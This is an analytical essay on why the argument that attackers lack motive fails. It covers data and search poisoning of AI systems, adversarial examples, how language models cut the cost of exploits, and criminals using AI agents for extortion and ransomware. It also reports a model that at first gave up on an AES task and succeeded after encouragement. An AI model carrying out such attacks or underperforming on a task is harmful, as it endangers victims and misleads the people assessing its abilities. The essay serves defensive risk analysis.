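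The rabies story does not prove that the activists poisoned a model. AI search tools read web pages when someone asks a question, so a false page can produce a false answer without being part of the training data. This can happen quickly. In an experiment quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put its author first. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating the ranking.

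Despite the post's title, that was almost certainly too fast for the page to have entered Gemini's training data. The remedy depends on whether a falsehood comes from search or from training. A company can stop its search tool from using a false page, but removing the page will not correct a model that has already learned the falsehood in training.

Amusement had also motivated attacks years before the 2022 survey. Kakkad and colleagues describe a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself. The users had changed what the model learned with no prospect of earning anything from it.

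### Propaganda in the archive

Governments and their supporters have a political reason to influence what chatbots say. Pravda, for example, is a group of websites that publish Russian propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It found 37 English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

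The articles are therefore available to anyone who trains a model on the archive. But Common Crawl gathers public pages automatically, so the articles' presence there does not show whether the publishers were writing for chatbots, human readers or both. Developers also filter the archive before they use it, so they may have removed some or all of the articles.

DFRLab predicted that the articles "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text, though it called the number of articles paltry beside the billions of pages in the archive. The prediction is plausible for obscure subjects, where a few thousand articles could make up most of a model's training text. On a well-known subject such as the war in Ukraine, the training text would also include a vast amount of other reporting. Measuring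 the articles' effect would require training similar models with and without them and comparing the answers.

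## What the cases share, and how often the argument is right

In each of these ten cases, someone thought that attackers would not bother, and the attack or something close to it happened anyway.

| Attack | Who dismissed it | Form of the argument | What they missed | Years until the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide hijacking | FAA analysts, 1999 | Not worth it; easier routes | Attackers who wanted deaths, not prisoners | 2 |
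| Poisoned salad bars | Health investigators, 1984 | No one wants it | A rehearsal for an election | Already over |
| Mass killing by terrorists | Brian Jenkins, 1975, with exceptions | Not worth it | Groups with no public to alienate | 19, to the Tokyo attack |
| Tampering with voting machines | Diebold's spokesman, 2006 | No one wants it | An official trying to prove a conspiracy | 15, a loose match |
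| Card payments without a PIN | British and French card bodies, 2010 | Easier routes; too difficult | One engineer equipping several thieves | About 1 |
| Ransomware | Critics of Young and Yung, after 1996 | Not worth it | A later way to collect ransoms | Up to 17 |
| Back door in Dual EC | Some cryptographers, 2007 | Not worth it | One supplier choosing for its customers | Probably under way |
| False LIBOR reports | The BBA and two BIS economists, 2008 | Not worth it | The value of a tiny change | Under way for 3 |
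| Majority attack on a cryptocurrency | Nakamoto, 2008 | Not worth it | Rented computers | 10, on a smaller currency |
| Poisoned AI training data | Some practitioners, 2022 | Not worth it | Protesters | About 4, no proven damage |

Seven of the ten dismissals relied at least partly on the claim that the attack would not be worth it. Most of the people who made this claim accepted that attackers existed, but misjudged what the attack would require or what the attackers would gain.

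In three cases (Oregon, LIBOR and Dual EC), the attack had probably begun before anyone dismissed it, so when people say "no one would do that", somebody may already be doing it.

### Different mistakes

In Oregon the motive was hidden, and the investigators could not have found it by working out what someone would gain or lose by poisoning a salad bar. They needed an informant or a police inquiry.

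The ransomware sceptics were roughly right until bitcoin gave extortionists a safer way to collect ransoms. Nakamoto's argument similarly weakened when people could rent computing power through online markets.

LIBOR's defenders underestimated a payoff in another market. Jenkins described most terrorist groups well, but not Aum Shinrikyo. The practitioners who dismissed data poisoning may also have been right about the attackers they had in mind, but they probably weren't considering people who want to damage AI for its own sake.

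The card bodies knew what thieves wanted and how the attack worked. They misjudged its cost because they pictured each thief working alone.

Some of these mistakes were easier to avoid than others. The card bodies and the defenders of LIBOR could have caught their mistakes with simple arithmetic and information they already had, but nobody in 1996 could have known that bitcoin would appear.

### How many software flaws do attackers use?

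Ten failures are weak evidence of how often the no-motive argument fails. Estimating that requires a base rate, the share of all comparable threats that someone carried out. Software has one of the best counts, because public lists record known vulnerabilities and security companies watch for attacks that use them. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in their early data that attackers had exploited only about one in twenty published vulnerabilities.

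Anyone who had dismissed every new vulnerability on the day it was published would therefore have been right about 95 per cent of the time. But that figure is closer to a base rate for attacks not happening than for attackers lacking a motive. A vulnerability may also go unexploited because it is too hard to exploit, because few people run the software, or because owners patch it in time.

The figure also depends on whether one counts individual vulnerabilities or whole companies. Suppose a company's systems contain 20 vulnerabilities, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exploitation. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With 100 vulnerabilities, it is more than 99 per cent. A security team that correctly dismisses almost every flaw on its list may therefore still be wrong to expect no attack.

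Some attacks that experts feared also did not appear for a long time. After Code Red, a self-spreading program, struck in 2001, researchers described how later worms could spread much faster. A talk at Black Hat (2007), a security conference, raised the question of where those worms were, and its slides described the research as "extremely good academic papers, but never incarnated". Someone who had dismissed those worms in 2001 would have counted as right in 2007, but not necessarily in later years.

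### Why most people escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why so many possible attacks never happen. They started from the fact that most internet users ignore most security advice and come to little harm. In one survey they cite, 90 per cent of people used the same password for more than one account. Yet according to estimates from about 2007, fewer than 5 per cent of users had an account hijacked each year.

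An attacker who wants to get at one particular person can look for that person's weakest defence. A criminal who attacks millions of strangers can't afford to study each of them, so he has to choose a method and try it on everyone. In simplified form, his expected profit is

(1 − *f*) × (sum of *p* × *g* over everyone attacked) − *C*.

Here *f* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud, *p* is the chance that a particular person falls for the attack, *g* is what the criminal would gain from that person, and *C* is the cost of attacking everyone targeted. The attack has to be profitable on average, so it may lose money overall even though it would work very well against some people.

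Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1 per cent of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. If the three are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. If each vulnerable account holds $100, a criminal gains on average a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 criminals have the same idea and share the proceeds, each gets a ten-thousandth of a cent. Someone who uses their dog's name is then safe because most other people chose a different kind of password.

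A criminal could do better by picking out promising victims. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) shows why this is hard when such victims are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. He must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. For comparison, in mammogram figures Herley cites, a positive result is about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among those without it.

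Even a successful break-in may earn little. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need helpers to receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley concluded that finding these helpers is a bigger obstacle for thieves than stealing passwords. He also cited an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

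This is the best general case for the no-motive argument, because it replaces a guess about what criminals want with a calculation that others can check. Herley also used it to identify attacks that everyone has to defend against, such as mass phishing, which costs little more to aim at a million people than at a thousand. The best candidates for neglect are attacks that take effort for each victim, have few profitable targets and are hard to turn into money.

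But the calculation covers only attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly excluded revenge, curiosity, fame and attackers who target one particular person. Herley's own example shows how much this leaves out. Attackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of the journalist Mat Honan and wiped several of his devices. Honan thought himself lucky that they had not gone after his bank account. Herley replied that they would probably have found it very hard to make money from what they had done. He may well have been right, but they did the damage without needing to earn anything from it.

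The two papers were also wrong about some attackers who did want money. Florêncio and Herley wrote of the no-PIN attack on bank cards that "there is no need to mount this attack", because American cards worked in Europe without that protection. Their paper appeared in 2011, the year a gang used the attack about 7,000 times. Their model allows for this because costs can differ between attackers, and the gang's engineer had made the attack cheap for his partners. Herley's later paper gave ransomware one sentence, calling it "another possible strategy" that worked best against people without good backups. The following years showed that many businesses lacked good backups.

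### Claims that nobody can disprove

People who warn about attacks have a logical advantage over people who dismiss them, because the claim that someone will eventually attack can come true at any time but can't be disproved by any number of years without an attack. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that security advice piles up as a result, because a new attack can show that people need another defence but no observation can show that they never needed an old one.

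His example is the expert advice to choose a different random password for every account and never write any down. Herley reported that following this advice for 100 accounts, with passwords of moderate strength, would mean memorising as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each rule protects against some attack, but nobody can follow them all. He added that he had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. This does not prove the password safe, and anyone who thinks it unsafe can always say that the attack has yet to come.

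As a remedy, Herley suggested stating the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and people who use the defence do no better than people who don't, the claim for it was wrong. He complained that "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition for this test, because nobody can say whether any real attacker has met it.

By this standard the no-motive argument looks better than the warnings it is used to dismiss, because a single attack can disprove "no one will do this". *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims this way, with each counterexample forcing an improvement. But a dismissal can also be stretched to fit the evidence. The practitioner who doubted in 2022 that anyone would be "sufficiently motivated" to poison training data could say after every failed attempt that the attacker was not motivated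 enough. A dismissal is also hard to disprove if victims can't recognise the attack, as when a stolen card produced a receipt that read "Verified by PIN".

### Tiny changes to images

AI research has its own example of a feared attack that hardly anyone seems to have used. Researchers found that they could make an AI system mistake what an image showed by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Many then tried to build systems that resisted such changes, and often described this as security work.

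Well over fifty papers had assumed an attacker who receives an image and may alter it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked who would attack a system this way. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could see, and found no convincing example.

The most common example was a stop sign altered to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of AI and works in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down. Another example was an impostor who wears specially printed glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance. A good disguise would be more useful to him, because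 it might also fool the guard.

This is the "easier route" form of the no-motive argument, but Gilmer and colleagues applied it to a method rather than to attackers in general. They listed people who were already trying to fool AI systems, including spammers who put advertisements in images and pirates who cropped or re-filmed pay-per-view broadcasts to avoid copyright filters. These people didn't need to hide their changes, because their audiences would accept them. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with an odd picture.

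Five years later, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do. A gradient here shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter a model's answer, and researchers use it to find the most damaging tiny changes. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no real incident that stemmed from a gradient-based attack.

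Apruzzese and colleagues then examined phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords, using data from a security company. In July 2022 the company's AI detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, they found tricks that criminals had used for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

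Researchers had largely overlooked how much money and effort such attacks take. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning presented at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

The evidence since then is thin. Criminals certainly get deceptive images past AI systems, and *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people are taken in by real phishing pages that had evaded a working detector. But an evasive page need not contain tiny, calculated changes, since removing a company's logo can be enough to defeat a detector that looks for logos. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns AI systems that watch computer networks for intruders, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of any concrete evidence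 that a real attacker had used gradients to avoid detection. It does not report a new search, so it adds little evidence about the intervening years.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported a somewhat less reassuring view from a July 2022 workshop of specialists. Attacks on modern AI systems had occurred mostly in research, but there was some evidence of real hackers exploiting the systems' weaknesses. The participants expected more such attacks wherever defeating a model would earn criminals money or give a government an advantage.

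Apruzzese and colleagues qualify their conclusion in their slides, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a victim might not be able to tell a calculated change from a lucky guess.

Gilmer and colleagues' argument has nevertheless held up well for the method they criticised. It would have been a mistake to conclude that nobody would attack AI systems, because attackers who have an easier method use it instead. Marketers and job applicants later tried to influence AI systems with hidden text and ordinary sentences.

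### When being right 95 per cent of the time is not enough

Suppose an organisation dismisses 1,000 threats and attackers carry out 50 of them, the same rate as in the early software data. The organisation was right 95 per cent of the time. If defending against each threat would have cost $10,000 and would have worked, dismissing them all saved money only if the 50 attacks cost less than $10 million in total.

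| | Each of the 50 attacks costs $100,000 | 49 cost $100,000 and one costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals that were right | 95% | 95% |
| Saved by not defending | $10 million | $10 million |
| Lost to attacks | $5 million | $24.9 million |
| Overall result | $5 million better off | $14.9 million worse off |

If the organisation had been able to tell which 20 of the 1,000 threats could cause the large loss, it could have avoided that loss by defending against those 20 for $200,000 and dismissing the rest. It would have needed to know how much damage each attack could do, which is often easier to estimate than whether anyone wants to carry it out.

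The same reasoning applies to AI models that resist deliberate deception, which researchers call robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies do not need them. Robust models cost more to train and usually make more ordinary mistakes. Leaving out the cost of training, and assuming that every mistake does equal harm, Raff and colleagues found that a robust model breaks even when

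loss of accuracy = accuracy of the normal model × share of inputs that are attacks.

If the normal model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. The robust model can therefore be less than one percentage point less accurate, so when attacks are rare a company may well do better with the normal model.

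Raff and colleagues acknowledged that a mistake caused by an attacker may be far more expensive than an ordinary one. A borrower approved by mistake may repay the loan, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If an attacker's success costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same cost model shows a robust model breaking even at only about 47 per cent accuracy, even though attacks are no more common and the attackers' motives are the same.

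But a large possible loss does not justify every defence. A $10,000 defence is worth buying against any loss above $200,000 if the odds of that loss are one in twenty, but if the odds are one in 100,000, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. Anyone can make a threat look worth defending against by imagining a big enough disaster, which is close to what Jenkins complained of after 2001. The base rate helps keep such fears in proportion, if the count behind it is reasonably accurate.

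### Hindsight, famous failures and hidden attacks

Famous failures make the no-motive argument look worse than it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 dismissals were wrong, and that people wrote about 40 of those but only 5 of the 950 that were right. Failures would then make up 40 of the 45 published cases, or 89 per cent, although the true failure rate was 5 per cent. The ten cases in the table have this bias.

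A loose definition of failure adds to the problem. The attacks on smaller cryptocurrencies and the Tina Peters case each disprove a premise of the original argument more clearly than its conclusion. If a dismissal has no end date, critics can also call it wrong nineteen years later, although it may have been good advice for most of that time.

Hindsight is a different problem, because it affects how people judge even a fairly chosen case. Once an attack has happened, people remember the warnings that pointed to it and forget the thousands of others. It is fairer to judge people by what they could reasonably have concluded at the time. By that standard, the FAA's analysts did badly, because evidence against their view was already available in 1999, while a company that ignored ransomware in 1997 acted reasonably.

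Hidden attacks have the opposite effect, making dismissals look more accurate than they are. If defenders dismissed 1,000 threats and know of 50 that led to attacks, the true number depends on how many attacks they notice. If they notice half, there were about 100 attacks and the dismissals were right 90 per cent of the time. If they notice one in five, there were about 250 and the figure falls to 75 per cent. Investigators took more than a year to recognise both the Oregon poisonings and Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to spread anthrax.

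Defenders are also less likely to notice an attack they have ruled out, because few people look for a crime they believe nobody would commit. The count of known attacks can therefore be least reliable for the threats that people dismiss most confidently. This may have happened with the no-PIN attack, since Murdoch heard that some banks started looking for it only after his group published it.

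## How AI changes the cost of attacks once thought unprofitable

Many possible attacks never happened because they took too much work for each victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* gives the example of breaking into the accounts of people who use their dog's name as a password, which requires learning each dog's name. A language model can now find that name in a stranger's posts for very little money, so such attacks cost less, even though criminals want money as much as before.

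### Why most people were not worth the trouble

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares spam, which costs little more to send to twice as many people, with attacks that take effort for each victim. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker with that budget who spent an hour on each victim, valued at the American minimum wage, could reach 386 people. To match the spammer's income, this attacker would have to make about 900,000 times as much from each person approached.

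In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of people and tailored ones fooled 72 per cent, or 4.5 times as many. But the spam earned only $0.000008 per message. That improvement would add $0.000028, so tailoring each message would have to cost less than three-thousandths of a cent, which is too little to pay a person to do it. Targeted attackers therefore needed victims who were unusually rich and easy to identify, and they left almost everyone else alone.

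In June 2010, a reading group discussing Herley's paper asked whether anyone could turn such laborious attacks into mass attacks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models would do so.

### Two thousand users at $5 each

An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw in software. Carlini and colleagues wrote its value to a criminal as

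value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

The formula covers only attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues set aside curiosity, ideology and espionage as motives. The formula also has no term for the risk of arrest.

Criminals ignored little-used software, even though it is often badly protected, because an attacker must first understand a program, and that takes about as long whether it has a thousand users or a million. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Honest researchers neglected small programs too, because finding flaws in them brought little money or recognition.

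Suppose a criminal can reach 2,000 users of an obscure program and make $5 from each.

| | Exploit costs $30,000 | Exploit costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 2,000 users | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Result | $20,000 loss | $9,500 profit |
| Users needed to break even | 6,000 | 100 |

The criminal's motive and income are the same in both columns, but the cheaper exploit makes the attack profitable. It also makes much smaller programs worth attacking. A program with 300 users was far too small to attack at the higher price, but at the lower price it would bring in $1,000 after costs.

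AI can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware operators treat every victim alike because they can't afford to study each computer, but many people would pay more to protect a particular secret than to recover their files. If AI could find those secrets and raise the average profit from $5 to $20, the 2,000 users would bring in $40,000, enough to make even the $30,000 exploit profitable.

### Searching Enron's emails

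Carlini and colleagues tested how well AI finds valuable information in about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They compared language models with a conventional tool that companies use to detect leaks of sensitive data.

| | Conventional tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | Slightly more than 300 | Over 600 |
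| Share of results that were correct | Just under 70% | Over 95% |
| Cost of searching all the emails | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |

The language model was much better but cost at least 40 times as much. Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would be the better choice for a criminal if a password was worth more than $0.40, assuming that weeding out wrong results cost nothing.

They warned against relying on the exact numbers, because people sent passwords by email far more often in 2002 than they do now. The experiment also only found the passwords, and Herley thought turning them into money was the harder part.

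The language model's advantage over the conventional tool was larger in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into those languages, the conventional tool found 21 passwords, less than a tenth as many as in English, while the language model's results changed by no more than 6 per cent. People who write in those languages had some protection because nobody had built good tools for searching their files, but language models remove that protection.

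A more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each employee's emails and correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If it cost $3,000, a blackmailer who found only this secret would have to get more than that from him to make a profit.

Carlini and colleagues also had a model look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time the researchers spent checking.

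They concluded that all these attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable but expected that to change soon. One small model in their tests cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 and was better at finding passwords. A similar fall in price would cut the $3,000 search for secrets to $30.

### What 2026 has overtaken

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and not yet good at finding new ones in popular software. They expected AI to help criminals mainly by doing simple work on a huge scale. The language model they used could describe flaws in browser extensions but could not build working attacks.

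This description of AI's skill is out of date. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software researchers tried it on.

Mythos Preview then found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the relevant mathematics, the model found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

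The model cost nearly $1,700 an hour. Its advantage was finding something the experts had missed, not a low price. The result would have been worthless to a thief because nobody had deployed HAWK. Even if HAWK had been in use, a criminal who made $5 from each victim would have needed 20,000 victims to recover the $100,000.

AI models have also broken schemes other than HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reported results from CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released in July 2026. Five models each broke 65 to 86 per cent of the easier schemes, and six to 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group.

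Models can also do more than their first answers suggest. When an Anthropic researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, it at first gave up because "there's nothing easy to find". After some encouragement, it made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher is still secure. A company that accepted the model's first answer would have recorded that it lacked this capability.

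Some exploits are still expensive. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that buyers pay millions of dollars for the best exploits against phones and browsers. It cautions that AI doesn't reduce the price of a reliable exploit to the cost of running a model, and that some of the flaws that AI reports may be useless to an attacker.

### What criminals have done with AI

In August 2025, three months after Carlini and colleagues published their predictions, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to automate almost every part of an extortion campaign. Claude read the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*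 reported at least 17 victims, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The campaign was close to the tailored extortion that the paper had predicted, though it targeted organisations, not private individuals.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. Several involved people the company linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of these people collected 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Ordinary software can do this search. AI made more difference in using the stolen keys, because working in an unfamiliar system used to take skill and time. Anthropic found that the thieves often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

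In one case, a thief went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That measures speed after a break-in, not how soon criminals exploit a newly discovered flaw. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, had used AI to find more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a single month.

Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malicious software against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to make spies' work harder by learning to recognise their tools, which the spies then had to replace. This group had automated much of the work of replacing them, although Carlini and colleagues had expected language models to add little to what governments could already do.

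Another attacker, a French-speaking activist with no apparent interest in profit, broke into the systems of European political and media organisations and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. For a month the activist ran the campaign entirely on AI access stolen from paying customers. Some of the ShinyHunters thieves also used stolen AI access, so the victims of one attack paid for the AI used in the next.

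Anthropic's evidence is limited because the company sells the models it describes, sees only what happens on its own services, and says it chose unusually notable cases. People still chose the targets in these cases. The company found no cyberattacks that used its most capable models, so the cases show what criminals could do with weaker ones.

Figures for how many criminals use AI are easier to find than figures for how much they earn from it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse had used AI to make malicious software or other attack tools. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) gives a higher figure for ransomware. Neither figure measures how many attacks would have been unprofitable without AI, since a gang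 that would have attacked anyway may use AI just to write its emails. Total ransom payments were roughly flat in 2025, so cheaper attacks had not yet brought the gangs more money overall.

### A ransom demand without a key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig, Clark's employer, believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent relied on known weaknesses in neglected systems. When a login failed, it found and fixed the cause within 31 seconds. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note.

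But the agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in bitcoin's technical documentation. The model may have repeated it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, though Clark could not rule out that the address belonged to the attacker.

Carlini and colleagues argued that criminals could tolerate unreliable models, because if 10 per cent of attacks fail, the attacks are worth only 10 per cent less. This is true when the failures are scattered among many victims, but if a model puts the wrong payment address in every ransom note, the criminal loses all the income. This limit may not last, because a human could supply the right address and make sure that the agent stores the decryption key.

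*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack in which a person and an AI agent each carried out parts of the work.

Clark expects AI agents to make it almost free to try every known flaw against every neglected system. If he is right, owners of old and obscure systems can no longer assume that nobody will bother to attack them.

### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same models. Carlini and colleagues spent an average of $1.35 to check each browser extension, which almost any developer could afford. HAWK's designers withdrew it after Anthropic's discovery, before anyone depended on it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, called this good news, because the review was meant to find such weaknesses early.

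The small programs that AI makes worth attacking often have nobody available to repair them. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the browser extensions, one developer replied and fixed the problem, and none of the others answered. A criminal who found the same flaws could have used them against users of the other extensions.

Checking an AI's findings also takes time. Mythos Preview found its attack on AES in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A company must also make sure that a fix doesn't break anything else, while a criminal can try an exploit and move on if it fails.

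Companies that sell AI can look for customers who use it to commit crimes, as Anthropic did. Carlini and colleagues recommended this but noted its main weakness, that criminals can run freely available models on their own computers. They also suggested watching for programs that search a computer for personal data. That would reduce the profit per victim, which could make an attack unprofitable even when the exploit costs almost nothing.

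### Getting paid and avoiding arrest

AI has done less to help criminals collect money and stay out of prison. Herley reported in 2014 that criminals could buy access to hijacked computers for $100 to $180 per thousand. Access was cheap because buyers had few ways to make money from it.

Bank fraud is limited mainly by the supply of helpers to pass on the stolen money. Each helper is useful for only one or two transfers before the bank starts to reverse them. A gang with 50 helpers can therefore make about 100 transfers, whether it has 1,000 stolen passwords or 100,000. Using AI to find more passwords doesn't increase the gang's income unless it can also recruit more helpers. Extortionists who collect cryptocurrency avoid this problem, which is one reason to expect AI to increase extortion more than bank theft.

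The risk of punishment also sets a minimum cost. The thief in the earlier example spends $6,000 on tools and time and counts the risk of punishment as another $3,000. If AI cuts the $6,000 to $100, the total falls from $9,000 to $3,100. Even if AI cut the $6,000 to zero, an attack that brought in $2,500 on average would not be worth making. But the risk of punishment protects individuals much less when one campaign has many victims, because $3,000 spread over 10,000 people comes to 30 cents each.

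AI can make arrest more or less likely. A criminal who uses a commercial model leaves a record of the crime with the model's owner, and Anthropic passed information from its investigations to the authorities. AI also did not prevent one of the ShinyHunters thieves from exposing the address of a server used in the attacks. But when criminals use a stolen AI account, their activity appears to come from the account's legitimate owner.

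## Weighing motive, capability and cost in an AI threat model

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security tried to quantify the risk of bioterrorism. For each of 28 biological agents, it asked experts how likely terrorists were to choose the agent, obtain it, pick a certain target and so on through a long chain of events. A National Research Council committee reviewed the method in 2008 and advised the department to correct the method's faults before basing decisions on it.

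The committee found mathematical errors, but it objected mainly to how the department had treated terrorists' choices. Its experts had estimated the probability of each choice as an engineer might for an earthquake or a faulty valve. But terrorists, unlike earthquakes, look for weak targets and change their plans in response to what defenders do. The committee therefore wrote that the probability of their choosing an attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

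The no-motive argument is open to the same criticism. An analyst who starts by setting intent to zero in Singer's formula treats intent as fixed, when it can change with the defences, the cost of an attack and what the attackers know.

### Attackers who respond

Five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They wrote that experts using the department's method would have given small probabilities to al Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing airliners as weapons, and that multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

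The example proves less than they suggest, because any attack described in detail is unlikely in advance, and a correct calculation adds up the probabilities of all possible attacks. The more serious mistake is to treat the choices of target and weapon as independent. If the experts gave each one chance in 100, the combination would then have one chance in 10,000. But attackers choose a weapon that suits the target, so the true figure could be much higher.

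*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) makes a more general criticism of formulas like Singer's. In the title's formula, threat is the chance of an attack and vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds. Multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer when one depends on the other.

Suppose the guards at a laboratory are careless half the time. An attack has a 90 per cent chance of success when they are careless and a 10 per cent chance when they are alert, so the average is 50 per cent. If the chance of an attack this year is 10 per cent, multiplying this by the average gives a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack. But attackers who watch the guards will strike when the guards are careless, which raises the chance to 9 per cent.

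Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in 2010. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough in such a new field, and that expected losses were a useful first indicator of risk. In their view, every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows at the time, so estimates about terrorists are not fundamentally different from estimates about machines or natural hazards.

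They had a point, because a department that doesn't know what terrorists will do still has to divide its budget, and probabilities are a clear way to express uncertainty. A model that calculates the attackers' best choice also depends on a guess about their motive.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the attacker's knowledge matters too. In their example, attackers have the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce deaths from one attack to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce deaths from either to 200,000.

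Without more information, the attackers will choose B. If they can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40 per cent of cases where it would not.

| Defence | Expected lives saved if attackers learn nothing more | Expected lives saved if they can test B first |
|---|---|---|
| Defend only against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Split the budget | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The attackers want the same thing in both columns, but the best defence differs, so a defender who knows exactly what the attackers want can still choose the wrong one.

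Ezell objected, correctly, that toy examples do not show that the critics' methods would work on a real problem. But one example is enough to disprove the claim that terrorists and machines pose the same kind of estimation problem. The left-hand column also partly supports Ezell, because the conventional method gives the right answer when attackers can learn little.

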